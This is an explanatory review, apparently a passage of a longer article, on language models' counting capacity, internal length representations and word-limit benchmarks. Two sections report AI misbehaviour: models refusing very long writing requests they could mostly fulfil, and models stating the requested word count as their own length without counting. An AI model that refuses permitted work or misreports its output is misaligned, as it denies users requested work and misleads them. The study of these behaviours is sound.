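Identical letters are also awkward to count in writing. If a model writes "37 so far", nothing in the row shows which letter was the thirty-seventh, so the model can't find its place again. To check this explanation, Dai and Fan gave three models long tasks with distinguishable steps. In one, each word pointed to another word, and the model had to follow the chain to its end. Claude Sonnet 5, which can count only about 90 letters, followed chains of about 300 links. It also kept a correct running total through 320 additions and subtractions, the most the test included.

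The first version of the study also tested whether counting draws on the same resources as other tasks. GPT-5.4 mini had to count between 32 and 96 markers while answering a question from a standard benchmark. Reasoning and coding questions increased its counting errors more than either irrelevant code of the same length or a second counting task did. Dai and Fan concluded that counting and solving complex problems compete for one limited resource.

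That conclusion has not held up well. The revised version reports a similar test, run five times on each of two models. Following a chain of words lowered Claude Sonnet 5's counting capacity to 67% of its normal value in every run. Applying a rule to a grid of digits lowered Gemini 3.7 Flash's capacity to 81%, and a grid of similar length with its answer printed in the prompt lowered it to 91%, but the runs varied too much to distinguish the two effects. A third task had seemed to lower the two models' capacity by 36% and 28% in single runs, but the effect disappeared in repeated runs. This leaves one clear case of interference, which could have several causes.

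### Why 20 items can be easy or impossible

Other studies seem to contradict these results, some finding counting much easier and others much harder. In *The Position Curse*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) asked models how many items were in a list of up to 20 letters or words. Each prompt included three solved examples, and the models answered without reasoning. In Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family, accuracy was 78% for a model with 2 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), 96% with 4 billion and 100% with 9 billion. Larger models also got nearly everything right.

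*Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (Shan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could count short records scattered through a long passage of unrelated text. In passages of about 1,000 tokens, the median accuracy of 12 models without reasoning was 100% for 3 records, 30% for 10 and 0% for 20.

The models in the two studies are of broadly similar size, so the difference must come mainly from the task. In a short list, every item counts, so the answer is the length of the list, and a model can get it by tracking position well. In the scattered version, the model can't infer the number of records from the length of the passage. It has to pick the records out of the surrounding text and combine them all in a single step.

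Unwanted items make counting harder even without long passages. Dai and Fan mixed other symbols into the rows given to six open models. When the models answered immediately, they got only 10 to 48% right, at counts they handled easily in rows of one symbol. GPT-4o mini shows the same contrast across two studies. It could count rows of up to 25 identical letters, but in comma-separated strings of 20 to 30 a's and b's, it counted the a's correctly only 19% of the time, although there were usually far fewer than 25 a's.

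Reasoning helped little with identical letters but a lot with scattered records. Shan and colleagues found gains of 28 to 63 percentage points, averaged over all the counts and passage lengths in their main test. With 5 records in 20,000 tokens, one mid-sized model from Google's Gemma 4 family went from 43% to 93%. A model that doesn't reason has to take in all the records together, whereas reasoning lets it list them one at a time. Because each record has its own content, the list shows which ones the model has already found.

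Listing also becomes less reliable as the number of records grows. If a model misses each record with a small probability *γ*, it finds all *N* of them with probability (1 − *γ*)^*N*. When *γ* is 2%, this probability is 90% for 5 records and 67% for 20. Longer passages make each record harder to find, so *γ* rises and the chance of finding every record falls faster.

How high a model can count also depends on the symbol and the separator. Claude Sonnet 4.6 counted comma-separated a's up to 370, but it reached only 96 with the Greek letter α and 42 when a section sign (§) separated the a's. Gemini 3.7 Flash reached about 350 with either separator. Across the 16 models, differences between models accounted for 77% of the variation in capacity, and the choice of symbol and separator accounted for 6%. Most of the rest came from particular combinations of these factors and from chance. The ranking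 of models is therefore fairly stable, although no model has a single counting limit.

A model can count a list correctly and still fail to find an item by its position. The models in *The Position Curse* that counted 20 items almost perfectly often failed to name the third or fifth item from the end. The 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model answered this kind of question correctly only 16% of the time. Even Claude Opus 4.6 was wrong 27% of the time when asked for the second-to-last of four letters. This could matter when a model revises an answer that is too long, because it has to locate the surplus items as well as detect that there are too many.

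### Which everyday limits are within reach

Almost every model that Dai and Fan tested can count well beyond what is needed for three paragraphs, five bullet points or seven items. Even DeepSeek V3.2, with a capacity of 12, can count to seven without reasoning. A numbered list makes counting easier still, since each number the model writes records the count so far. When a current model gives eight items instead of seven, an inability to count to seven is therefore an unlikely cause. A habit of writing lists of a certain length, or a competing demand such as covering eight topics, is more plausible.

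Word limits are a harder case. A 50-word biography is at the median counting capacity. A 100-word summary is close to the capacity of Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, above that of many smaller models, and well below that of Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. Only a handful of models, mostly older versions of Claude Opus, could count 500 identical letters, and none could count 1,000. Inability to count that high is therefore a reasonable explanation for missing a 1,000-word target, as long as the model has no tools and can't count in writing.

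These comparisons assume that counting the words in a summary is like counting a row of repeated "a"s. Words may be easier to count because they differ from one another, so a model that numbers them in writing can keep its place. But they may also be harder, because they vary in length and number of tokens, and changes as small as a new separator have cut some models' counting capacity by more than half.

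Counting a finished row also differs from producing one of the right length. When Dai and Fan asked Claude Sonnet 5 to copy a row instead of counting it, it reproduced up to 448 letters exactly, about five times as many as it could count. The model could copy the right number of letters without having to count them. A model writing a summary has no text of the required length to copy, so its success at copying doesn't carry over to word limits.

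### From counting letters to following rules

In the first version of their study, Dai and Fan concluded much more broadly that language models cannot reliably carry out even simple rules, and that success on other tests hides this weakness. They inferred this from their account of how models count. Based partly on measurements inside Google's Gemma 3, they argued that models use a limited set of internal states, much as people count on their fingers, and guess once those states run out.

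The narrow part of this argument is sound, because a model that could apply the rule "add one for each letter" at any length would not fail abruptly at 92. The failure is also hard to notice, since the wrong answer is usually a plain number like the right ones before it. A model's confirmation that a text has exactly 500 words is therefore unreliable.

The inference from counting to following rules in general is much weaker. The test takes away the methods a person would normally use to follow this rule, such as pointing at each letter or marking it off. Someone counting 300 identical letters by eye alone would probably lose count too, and we wouldn't conclude that they can't follow rules. In the later experiments, Claude Sonnet 5 applied a rule correctly through hundreds of steps when it could tell the steps apart, so its limit of about 90 does not come from a general inability to repeat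 a simple operation.

The first version also had models count the records in which a keyword matched the innermost of several nested words, to show that the problem goes beyond rows of letters. GPT-5.4 handled 416 matches, while seven other OpenAI models failed at 32. But this task still involves counting, with a harder condition for what to count, so it can't show how well models follow rules that involve no counting.

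Counting capacity does not appear to measure how well models follow rules in general. In 2026, Claude Opus's capacity fell from about 620 in version 4.6 to 133 or less in version 4.8, but over the same releases its score rose on ARC-AGI-2, a test in which models must work out a rule from examples and apply it to a new case.

Some evidence connects counting with longer tasks. METR, a research organisation, estimates the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long the task takes people. Across 24 models, counting capacity correlated with this estimate at 0.74, even after Dai and Fan accounted for general capability. They found the correlation by searching through 66 benchmarks, and it held after they corrected for that search. But adding counting capacity to a general measure of capability did not clearly improve predictions of the METR estimate for developers left out of the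 analysis. In the revised version of their paper, Dai and Fan no longer claim that models cannot follow rules. They present the link between counting and long tasks as a hypothesis, and say their study does not show that counting is either necessary or sufficient for such work.

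## What models represent internally about length

A model that writes 112 words instead of 100 may have lost count, or it may have an accurate count that doesn't affect when it stops. Researchers can't tell which from the answer alone, so they study the model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes for each token at every layer.

A linear probe is a weighted sum of activations that researchers fit to predict some quantity, such as the number of characters so far. If it predicts well on new texts, the activations contain that information, although the model may not use it. An intervention changes the activations while the model is running, for example by overwriting them with activations from another text. If the output changes to match, the model uses that information.

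### How Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines

The most detailed study, *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), is about characters rather than words. It examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, continues text with a fixed line width, as in old emails and court rulings. The model has to infer the width from earlier lines, keep track of the characters in the current line, and start a new line when the next word won't fit. It adapted to every width from 15 to 150 characters, and usually broke lines in the right places by the third line.

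In one of the prompts, the line width is 50 characters and the current line has 42. The next word, "aluminum", would add ten characters, including its space and full stop, so the model should break the line.

The model first estimates the line's character count from the lengths of its tokens. Some attention heads in the first layer attend to the last line break for the first few tokens of a line, then spread their attention over recent tokens. The attention that remains on the line break indicates roughly how many tokens have passed. The heads in effect multiply this number by four, about the average length of a token in characters, and adjust the result if recent tokens are longer or shorter than average. Five heads in the first layer estimate the character count with an R² of 0.93, where 1 is a perfect fit. Adding the second layer's heads raises the R² to 0.97.

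The model represents the character count as a position on a twisting curve in six dimensions. With a single dimension, 150 counts would either be too close together to tell apart or need very large numbers. The curve keeps neighbouring counts distinct, but precision falls as the count rises, because each of the ten features that make up the curve responds to a wider range of counts than the one before. Probes for the exact count had a typical error of 5 characters.

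To compare the count with the line width, the model uses a second curve, stored at the line breaks, that represents the widths of earlier lines. Certain attention heads rotate the two curves so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. Such a head attends strongly to the line break when the current line is nearly full. One head would confuse 5 remaining characters with 17, but several heads with different offsets can tell them apart.

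Finally, the model compares the remaining space with the length of the word it predicts next. It represents these two quantities in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. On real text, such a boundary ranked a place that needed a line break above one that didn't in 91% of comparisons.

Gurnee and colleagues intervened on these representations to check that the model relies on them. Removing the six dimensions that hold the character count made the model much worse at predicting line breaks but hardly affected its other predictions. In the "aluminum" prompt, replacing the activations for 42 characters with average activations for other counts changed whether the model broke the line. Changing the model's estimate of the remaining space had a similar effect.

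The researchers also built what they call visual illusions. In records of changes to computer code, the characters "@@" mark a place where a line count might restart. Inserting "@@" into ordinary prose without changing the line length disrupted the model's prediction of a line break, and some counting heads attended to the "@@" as well as to the previous line break. Most of the 180 two-character insertions tested had only a moderate effect, and the few with a large effect were mostly code symbols or separators. The counter is therefore a set of learned shortcuts that work well on familiar text but that unusual text can disrupt.

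This is strong evidence that a model writing in one pass can track length, at least to some extent. However, a small counting error matters in line breaking only if it changes whether the next word fits. Line breaking is also common in pretraining data, while writing to an announced word count is rare. Training may therefore have taught models to count the characters in a line well, but not to count the words in an answer equally well.

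### Mixed results in open models

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) repeated parts of the study in open models, using 1,000 documents wrapped at 150 characters. The table shows how often the models predicted a line break where one belonged, and how well a probe could read the character count at the best layer. For Gemma 3 and GPT-2, the first figure is the range across model sizes.

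| Model | Correct line breaks | Best probe fit (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 78% | 0.87 |
| Pythia 410M | 64% | 0.72 |
| Qwen3 8B | 63% | 0.85 |
| Gemma 3 | 64–75% | 0.49 (4B model) |
| GPT-2 | 12–20% | 0.36 (one model) |

Pythia 410M did far better than the largest GPT-2 model despite being smaller, which T-Tech attributes mainly to differences in training data. The low probe score for Gemma 3 4B also shows that a weak signal at one layer doesn't mean poor performance. The count was easiest to read in the third layer or later, whereas Haiku has a good estimate after two layers. The replication didn't include interventions, so these results are only correlations.

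*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (Todd, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found a similar curve in three dimensions in the open model Llama-3.1-8B. Removing it sharply increased line-breaking errors, while removing three random dimensions had almost no effect. So the open model also uses its character count, but not very precisely. Its line breaks missed the target width by 13.5 characters on average, and by 32.9 when it had seen only one to three earlier lines.

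Fine-tuning on correctly wrapped text reduced the average error to 4.6 characters. The training used widths only up to 150, but the model improved at nearly every width tested, up to 300. The curve became only slightly more regular. When Todd and colleagues copied the cleaner curve from the fine-tuned model into the original, the error fell only from 13.5 to 12.9. Most of the gain must therefore have come from changes elsewhere in the model, possibly in how it uses the count. This fits the view that the original model had more information about length than it used.

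It is unclear how far this mechanism extends to other kinds of counting. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) looked for similar curves for quantities such as bracket depth, indentation and table position in three open models. They found neat curves when the model could work out the quantity from the current token. When it had to combine information from many positions or interpret meaning, the representations were more complicated or had no clear structure. Counting the words in an answer also requires combining information from many positions, so models may not represent word counts with a neat curve.

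### Counting down to a requested length

In line breaking, the model infers the limit from the text, whereas the user states a word limit. Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, studied requests such as "Write a 10-word sentence ending in the word 'telescope'" in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Sentences of fewer than 11 words almost always had exactly the requested length. Errors grew slowly beyond that, reaching a median of just under 4 words at 24 words.

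The researchers looked for where the model keeps the requested number by copying activations from a prompt asking for a shorter sentence into a prompt asking for a longer one. Copying them at the "-word" token made the model much more likely to write the final word at the shorter length. This worked only up to layer 18, so later layers no longer use the number from that token. The researchers also found three attention heads in layer 18 whose combined output grows as the sentence approaches its requested length. These heads compare the current position with the target using the same kind of aligned curves that Haiku uses.

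The same heads are active near the end of tweets, lines of haiku and cells in text tables. When the text is a series of random-character strings, the model infers the target length from the earlier strings. Dunefsky and colleagues could make the model end a string after 10 to 24 characters instead of 30 to 50 by changing the activations at the ends of the earlier strings.

For short sentences, the model represents the requested number, tracks its position and compares the two. It may still have a way of counting down when it misses a longer target. Errors that grow with the target suggest that this mechanism loses precision, which favours a capability gap as the explanation. But the size of the errors alone doesn't rule out a tendency to write sentences of a usual length.

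### Predicting how much remains

Models also contain information about the length of their answers when the prompt doesn't specify one. In *How Much is Left?*, Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) fitted linear probes to three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to predict how many tokens an answer would have. On natural-language questions, a probe that read the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, had 12% to 43% less error than guessing the dataset's median length for every answer.

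For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the probe was off by 42 tokens on average and the baseline by 59. A simple formula based on the words and length of the prompt achieved about half of this improvement, so much of it doesn't require access to the model's plans.

An error of 42 tokens is about 32 words, which is far too large for hitting exactly 100 words. The model may still represent a requested length more precisely, since these questions didn't request one. The probe predicts an expected length, but answers to the same question vary. When the researchers generated ten answers to the same question, each answer's length differed from the median of the other nine by an average of 35 tokens, and no prediction from the prompt alone could remove that variation.

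When the prompt did fix the length, the probe could be much more accurate. When Llama was asked to count down to zero from a given number, up to 300, the probe's average error was 5 tokens, compared with 150 for the baseline. For counting up, the probe's average error was 30 tokens. The probe's estimates still weren't exact, but a linear probe may miss information that the model can use.

The prediction also changes as the model writes. On GSM8K, a probe that read Llama's activations at every token was off by 37 tokens on average, compared with 44 for a simple countdown from the first estimate. In Qwen3-4B, the predicted remaining length rose by 72.8 tokens on average when the model wrote "Wait", a word that often introduces a correction. At comparable positions without the word, it fell by 0.7 tokens. The model may expect more work after noticing a mistake, or the probe may just be responding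 to the word itself. The test included only 55 cases.

Merzouk and colleagues then tested whether changing the signal would change the length. They pushed Llama's activations along the probe's direction at layer 24 while it answered GSM8K problems. Answers averaged 227 tokens without the push and between 155 and 283 with it, depending on how hard and which way they pushed. They also tried two other layers, with much less orderly results. They didn't compare this with pushing in a random direction or check whether the answers remained correct. The experiment shows that pushing along the probe's direction can influence length, but not that the model normally uses that direction to decide when to stop.

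All of these results exclude answers that reached the limit of 1,024 tokens before finishing. For Llama, this removed at most 0.5% of answers on GSM8K but 31 to 37.5% on a dataset of long reasoning problems. The results for that dataset therefore provide little evidence about the longest answers, which may be the hardest to predict.

Other work finds early information about length. *LARFT* (2026), a study of training for length awareness, could predict the final length from the first generated token, but only from about the tenth layer onwards. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) describes a model that drafts all positions together and refines them over several steps. When the model was prompted to explain photosynthesis in two sentences, an answer longer than 55 tokens was almost ruled out after the first step, before the words were settled. The final answer had 50 tokens. Most assistants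 write from left to right and can't reserve space in this way.

### Changing length through a few units

Moon, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Length Representations in Large Language Models*, asked models to shorten sentences and tested which activations could predict how many tokens the model had written so far. The attention output of the second layer did so almost perfectly, with an R² of up to 0.99. This is not very surprising, because language models normally receive information about token positions, and it doesn't show that they can count words.

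Their interventions are more informative. In Llama-2-13B-Chat, they found individual entries in the activations, called units, that were related to length, more strongly when the prompt stated the target length and the number of tokens to remove. With such prompts, multiplying these units by a positive number usually made summaries shorter, and multiplying them by a negative number made them longer. In one example, multiplying ten units by 10 shortened a seven-word summary to six words, and multiplying them by −10 lengthened it to 19. Changing units unrelated to length had no effect.

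Moon and colleagues had to fine-tune models with grouped-query attention, a memory-saving design common in newer models, before they could control the models' output length this way. Where the method works, it shows that length can change somewhat independently of content. Training could therefore make answers longer or shorter without teaching a model to count, which must be possible if the training-incentive explanation is right. But neither this method nor the one used by Merzouk and colleagues makes a model stop at an exact number.

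### Lost counts and unused counts

In the first version of their counting study, Dai and Fan looked inside Google's Gemma 3 27B to see why counting suddenly fails. When counting rows of identical letters, the model made its first error at 27 letters. Probes at four layers showed a count signal that rose linearly with the number of letters, but this pattern disappeared at the point where the correct answers stopped. Past that point, the model often no longer favoured the correct number over the alternatives.

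To test how the count reaches the answer within the working range, the researchers took a row of ten letters and replaced its activations with those from rows of other lengths. Replacing the letters' activations changed the answer most around layer 31 of 62, while replacing those of the last token before the answer changed it only after about layer 50. The model seems to build up the count across the letters in its middle layers and move it to the end of the prompt in later ones. If that count disappears at 27 letters, the model lacks the information it needs, which favours a capability gap as the explanation.

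In the revised version, however, Dai and Fan found that some of the signal remained past the point of failure in six open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters. At the earliest layer they probed, the estimated count kept rising with the true count, at 0.3 to 0.5 times its earlier rate in five models and much more slowly in the sixth. At the last layer, the estimate fell as the true count rose. No layer gave the exact count, so the models represented the number only roughly.

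The revised version also weakens one argument from the first. Dai and Fan had tried to correct failed counts in Gemma by setting the count signal at the last token to its correct value, but this didn't work reliably. In the six models, changing this signal at the last token hardly ever altered the answer, even when they set it to counts the models normally handle. The probe may have found a signal that the model doesn't use at that point, so the failed correction is weak evidence about whether the count was lost.

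Much smaller models show more clearly that a model can represent a count without using it. In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, Venkatesh (2026) asked five models with 1 to 7 billion parameters to count ten repetitions of "apple". Llama-3.2-1B always answered 8, but a probe could read the correct count almost perfectly at every layer after the initial embedding. One feed-forward component near the end of the model overwrote this count with 8, whatever the length of the list, and switching that component off changed the answer. Two other models also miscounted when the words were separated by spaces but counted correctly when they were separated by commas.

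The success with commas is strong evidence that those two models can count to ten. The probe result is weaker evidence, because each extra "apple" made the otherwise unchanged prompt one token longer. The probe could have detected the prompt's length, which the model might not be able to use as a count.

When a model represents the right count internally but doesn't use it in its answer, a fault between the count and the output is a more natural explanation than a training incentive, because it is hard to see what would reward answering 8 when there are 10 apples. For the user, this is still a capability gap. A little training might close it quickly because the model already has most of what it needs, so a quick gain would not prove that a bad incentive caused the error.

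## How well models meet word limits

Tests of word limits measure the whole task, while counting tests and studies of activations each examine one part of it. The model has to write something sensible and also end it at the right word. The scores show how close models get, but not which part went wrong when a score is low.

In an early test, reported in *Evaluating Large Language Models on Controlled Generation Tasks*, Sun, Tian and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT the beginning of a sentence and its last word, and asked for an exact number of additional words, from 2 to 10. ChatGPT added the right number 41% of the time. Its success rate dropped from above 60% for five words to about 40% for six, and its failures were always too short. Adding three worked examples to the prompt lowered the overall rate to 37%, apparently because ChatGPT copied the length of the examples.

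Sun and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2-large, an older and much weaker model, for the task, and it succeeded 64% of the time. So ChatGPT's failures don't show that the task was too hard for a language model of 2023, and lack of training on the task is at least as likely a cause. These results are now dated, and later tests use longer texts and newer models.

### Ten lengths and three kinds of limit

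*LIFEBENCH*, which Zhang and colleagues published in 2025, starts from 360 prompts, half in English and half in Chinese. They are 120 questions, 40 long documents to summarise, 80 reasoning problems and 120 creative writing tasks. The researchers combined each prompt with ten lengths, doubling from 16 to 8,192 words, and three kinds of limit ("equal to", "at most" and "at least"). They gave the resulting 10,800 requests to 26 models, the newest from early 2025.

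For English, the program counts each unbroken run of letters, digits and apostrophes as a word. By this rule, "The part-time clerk doesn't work after 6." has eight words, one more than splitting at the spaces would give. For Chinese, the program counts characters.

The score for an exact limit penalises short answers more than long ones. As worked out earlier, for a 100-word target, a 112-word answer scores 79 and an 88-word answer scores 55. A score of 60 means the answer is 26% too long or 10% too short. A model could average 79 without ever hitting its target, so the average score is not a pass rate.

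On exact limits, 23 of the 26 models had average scores below 60. The table shows the scores of the other three models and two weaker ones at five of the ten lengths, with each model's average over all ten.

| Model | 16 words | 128 words | 1,024 words | 4,096 words | 8,192 words | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 97 | 82 | 78 | 67 | 17 | 75 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 58 | 77 | 58 | 47 | 36 | 61 |
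| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81 | 73 | 37 | 54 | 39 | 60 |
| GPT-4o | 57 | 67 | 69 | 4 | 2 | 49 |
| GLM-4-9B-Chat | 53 | 36 | 58 | 4 | 2 | 35 |

GPT-4o did about as well at 1,024 words as at 128, but much worse at longer lengths. An error that came only from losing count would probably grow more smoothly. Reasoning did not always improve scores. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 61 with reasoning and 55 without, Qwen3-32B scored almost the same either way, and Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 44 with reasoning and 48 without.

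The averages also make some models look worse at English than they are. In English, GPT-4o mini's mean length was within 5% of the target at six of the seven lengths up to 1,024 words, and 12% over at the other, 512 words. In Chinese, its mean was 28% to 39% over at every length from 32 to 512 characters. Long and short answers can cancel out in a mean, so individual English answers may still have missed the target, but the model showed little overall tendency to write too much or too little in English.

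Nineteen of the 26 models scored lowest on summaries. To test whether the long source documents were responsible, Zhang and colleagues cut texts to different lengths and asked models to continue them. Scores for 21 models fell markedly as the source got longer. A longer source doesn't add words to the answer, so the drop can't come from having more words to count. But the model has more text to keep separate from its own, and more material to fit into an answer of the same length.

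### Why "at most" is easier

The scoring drops the penalty for short answers when the limit is "at most" and for long answers when it is "at least". Nineteen models averaged above 90 on "at most", and GPT-4o's score rose from 49 to 97.

An upper limit tests a model's control of length only when it is below the length the model would otherwise write, so the higher scores on "at most" limits don't require better control. In an additional test with a limit of 16,384 words, GPT-4o wrote about 650 words under "at most" and scored 100. Under "equal to" it wrote about 1,000 words and scored 0.9, although its maximum output was too short for a full-length answer. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, scored 53 on "at most 16 words" and above 95 on every "at most" limit from 512 words up.

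Instructions to write "at least" a given number of words show the opposite pattern. Nearly all models met minimums of up to 512 words, but 18 of the 26 scored below 40 when the minimum was 8,192.

*Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* (Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan, 2026) provides evidence that an upper word limit affects models' answers even when it is far above their usual length, although a literal reader would ignore such a limit. The researchers asked eight models 28 contested questions, such as whether to abolish capital punishment, with five different limits and with no limit. Each model answered each version of each question five times. The table shows the average number of words for three of the limits and for no limit.

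| Model | Cap of 50 | Cap of 200 | Cap of 1,000 | No cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 49 | 190 | 881 | 422 |
| Kimi K3 | 48 | 190 | 732 | 441 |
| GPT-4o | 45 | 185 | 504 | 268 |
| GLM-5.2 | 44 | 168 | 587 | 382 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 43 | 163 | 571 | 373 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42 | 146 | 612 | 393 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 41 | 143 | 442 | 317 |
| Grok 4 | 36 | 107 | 280 | 181 |

Most models stayed fairly close to the caps of 50 to 200 words, though Grok 4 used little more than half of the 200. With a cap of 1,000, the models' averages ranged from 280 to 881 words. An answer shorter than its cap still meets the limit, and every average was below its cap. But with an average of 49 words under a cap of 50, many individual answers could have exceeded 50, and Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan don't report how many did.

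The last two columns show that a cap of 1,000 words made answers 1.4 to 2.1 times as long, even though all eight models normally wrote fewer than 450 words and so already met it. The models seem to have treated the cap partly as a hint about the length the user wanted. That is often a reasonable guess, since people who mention 1,000 words usually expect more than a few paragraphs.

### Stopping early and refusing

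When *LIFEBENCH* asked for exactly 8,192 words, 15 of the 26 models averaged less than half of that, and seven averaged less than a quarter. Some of the models could not have written that much in English, because the services that ran Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and the Qwen3 models allowed at most 8,192 tokens of output, or roughly 6,100 English words. Even a response that used the full limit would have scored only 29 points.

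GPT-4o doesn't have this excuse. Its maximum of 16,384 tokens leaves room for about 12,000 words, but in English it stopped after about 1,000.

Models respond to the word limit in a prompt, at least up to a point. Zhang and colleagues changed only that limit and measured how strongly four open models favoured the token that ends an answer. In Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, the tendency to stop weakened as the limit rose to 2,048 words. At the longest limits, this pattern broke down or reversed in all four models.

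Models sometimes refused to write the full text. The researchers searched answers for phrases such as "I'm unable to" and "exceeds the capacity". They classed answers containing such phrases as direct refusals if they had fewer than 100 words, and otherwise as refusals with an attempt, such as an outline or an opening chapter. Both kinds were almost absent when the requested length was 1,024 words or less, and remained below 5% for most models at 4,096. At 8,192 words, the average refusal rate across models exceeded 10%, and o1-mini and o3-mini refused nearly half the time.

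In one case, o3-mini wrote, "I'm sorry, but I won't be able to produce an output that long." Its other results contradict this. When asked for at least 8,192 words, it fell only 12% short on average and scored 76, compared with 17 when asked for exactly 8,192. It could usually write a text of nearly that length, so its refusals are poor evidence that it lacked the ability. It might have had good reason to doubt that it could hit exactly 8,192 words, but the only reason it gave in the quoted refusal was the length.

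Zhang and colleagues suspect that safety training taught OpenAI's models to decline very long requests. That can't be the only cause, because they also found refusals in base models, which have had no such training. Training can also make a model write more without teaching it to match a requested length. LongWriter-GLM4-9B, which was trained to produce long texts, scored 34 at 8,192 words, compared with 2 for GLM-4-9B-Chat. But at 16 words it scored 36, compared with 53 for GLM-4-9B-Chat, and its average over all ten lengths was only two points higher.

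### Miscounting, and not counting at all

A model that writes 112 words and reports 100 may have miscounted, or it may have repeated the number in the request without counting. A model that miscounts needs a better method or a tool, while one that doesn't count might improve if it were made to count.

Zhang and colleagues gave models length limits from 128 to 8,192 words and asked them to end each text with its actual word count, not the target. Most models' reported counts were closer to the target than the texts' actual lengths were. GLM-4-9B-Chat reported the target itself. Other models gave counts between the target and the actual length, as if the target had influenced their estimates. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o1-mini consistently reported fewer words than they had written.

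The paper describes some models as "deceiving" themselves. A simpler explanation is that a request for 512 words makes 512 a very likely number for the model to write after a label such as "word count". The reported count is false either way and will mislead a user who relies on it, but calling it deception would require evidence that the model had a better count available. The experiments on repeated words showed that some models represent a count they fail to output, but nobody has checked for this in the texts from *LIFEBENCH*.

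The researchers also found that models that reported the length of their text more accurately tended to meet their limits better, and took this as a sign that length awareness matters. Part of this link is automatic. If a model always reports the target as its length, its report is off by exactly as much as its text, so a model that writes closer to the target will also appear to know its length better.

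Xiao and colleagues found a similar link between estimating length and keeping to limits in small open models. The models' estimates of the length of their own texts got worse as the texts grew, whether the unit was tokens, words or sentences. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct estimated words much better than tokens and kept to word limits better than to token limits. This comparison is more convincing than one between different models, because general ability stays the same and only the unit changes.

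*LIFEBENCH* also tested whether models could insert a marker after every 100 words. Most kept the intervals close to 100 in texts of moderate length. In longer texts, some models' intervals became less regular, and those of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct ranged from 50 to 800 words. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning spaced its markers accurately at every length tested, although it scored only 47 when asked for exactly 4,096 words in the main test. It could apparently measure out 100 words at a time but not produce the right total. The markers may also have helped it keep track.

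Three reasoning traces from Claude 3.7 Sonnet show the difference between counting wrong and claiming a length without counting. The task was to expand a five-sentence story about a trip to the beach.

For a target of 16 words, the model numbered each word of several drafts. It once counted a full stop as the sixteenth word, then flagged the mistake and tried again. After 466 words of reasoning, it produced a sentence of exactly 16 words.

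When asked for 1,024 words, the model counted one sentence or short passage at a time. It counted "It looked like the perfect day for the beach" as ten words instead of nine, and a 23-word passage as 19. If the text is split at the spaces, nine of the first twelve counts in its most detailed tally are wrong, but the errors mostly cancel out, giving a total of 162 instead of 164. The model eventually wrote that it had exactly 1,024 words. Its last full draft had 1,018, six short of the target, but it failed to reproduce that draft in its answer, which had 1,088.

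Asked for a story of 8,192 words, the model planned nine parts totalling about 8,200 words. It then drafted the story in five longer sections totalling about 8,600 words, but recorded the length as "approximately 8200", the total from its plan. The trace doesn't show it counting the words. The final story had 8,961 words.

These are single examples, and better than the model's usual work. The two longer answers would earn 88 and 83 points, against averages of 58 and 36 at those lengths. Still, they suggest why a reasoning model can be reliable at 16 words and unreliable at 8,192. Numbering every word takes more work as the text grows, and the model switches to quicker, less accurate methods. It states the total with much the same confidence in all three cases.

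### How the wording of a limit changes the result

*BeLLMan* found the benefit of adding "exactly", mentioned earlier, when it compared three prompts for summarising computer networking papers on only one model, Gemma 3 27B. It also tested several models with the plainer prompt "summarize in N words", for limits from 100 to 1,000. Larger models generally came closer to the target than smaller ones from the same family, and GPT-4o came closest of all.

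That result is compatible with GPT-4o's poor average in *LIFEBENCH*. *BeLLMan* used median lengths, which can be near the target even when few answers hit it, and it left out the very long limits where GPT-4o did far worse. In the English part of *LIFEBENCH*, GPT-4o's mean length was also within 12% of the target at every length up to 1,024 words.

Newer models still miss very short targets. In June 2026, Zhan and colleagues gave 13 models 100 simple questions with targets of 5, 8, 10 or 12 words, and repeated each phrasing of the request three times. When the request said "Answer using exactly", Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded 82% of the time and GPT-5.5, with reasoning off, 63%. Eleven models averaged 49.5%, and their answers were off by an average of 0.7 words. The other two, both versions of Gemini, wrote about three words whatever the target. The researchers excluded them because they couldn't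 rule out a fault in how their own software had collected the answers.

Wording seemed to have little effect on Claude Opus 4.8 in the comparison described at the start, where its success rate fell only from 82% to 79%. Other phrasings lowered its success rate much more. The next table gives success rates from a second round of tests, which tried more ways of excluding other lengths. N stands for the target.

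| Model | "Answer using exactly N words" | "Your answer should have no length other than N words" | "Use no word count except N" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81% | 67% | 24% |
| GPT-5.5, reasoning off | 64% | 62% | 32% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 56% | 54% | 42% |
| GPT-4o mini | 55% | 28% | 23% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54% | 36% | 8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53% | 33% | 32% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 37% | 20% | 2% |

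Under the last phrasing, Claude Opus 4.8 falls from first place to fifth among the 11 models, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 takes first. The order reverses for 24% of the pairs of models that can be ranked under both phrasings. A ranking based on one phrasing of the limit therefore partly measures how well each model handles that wording.

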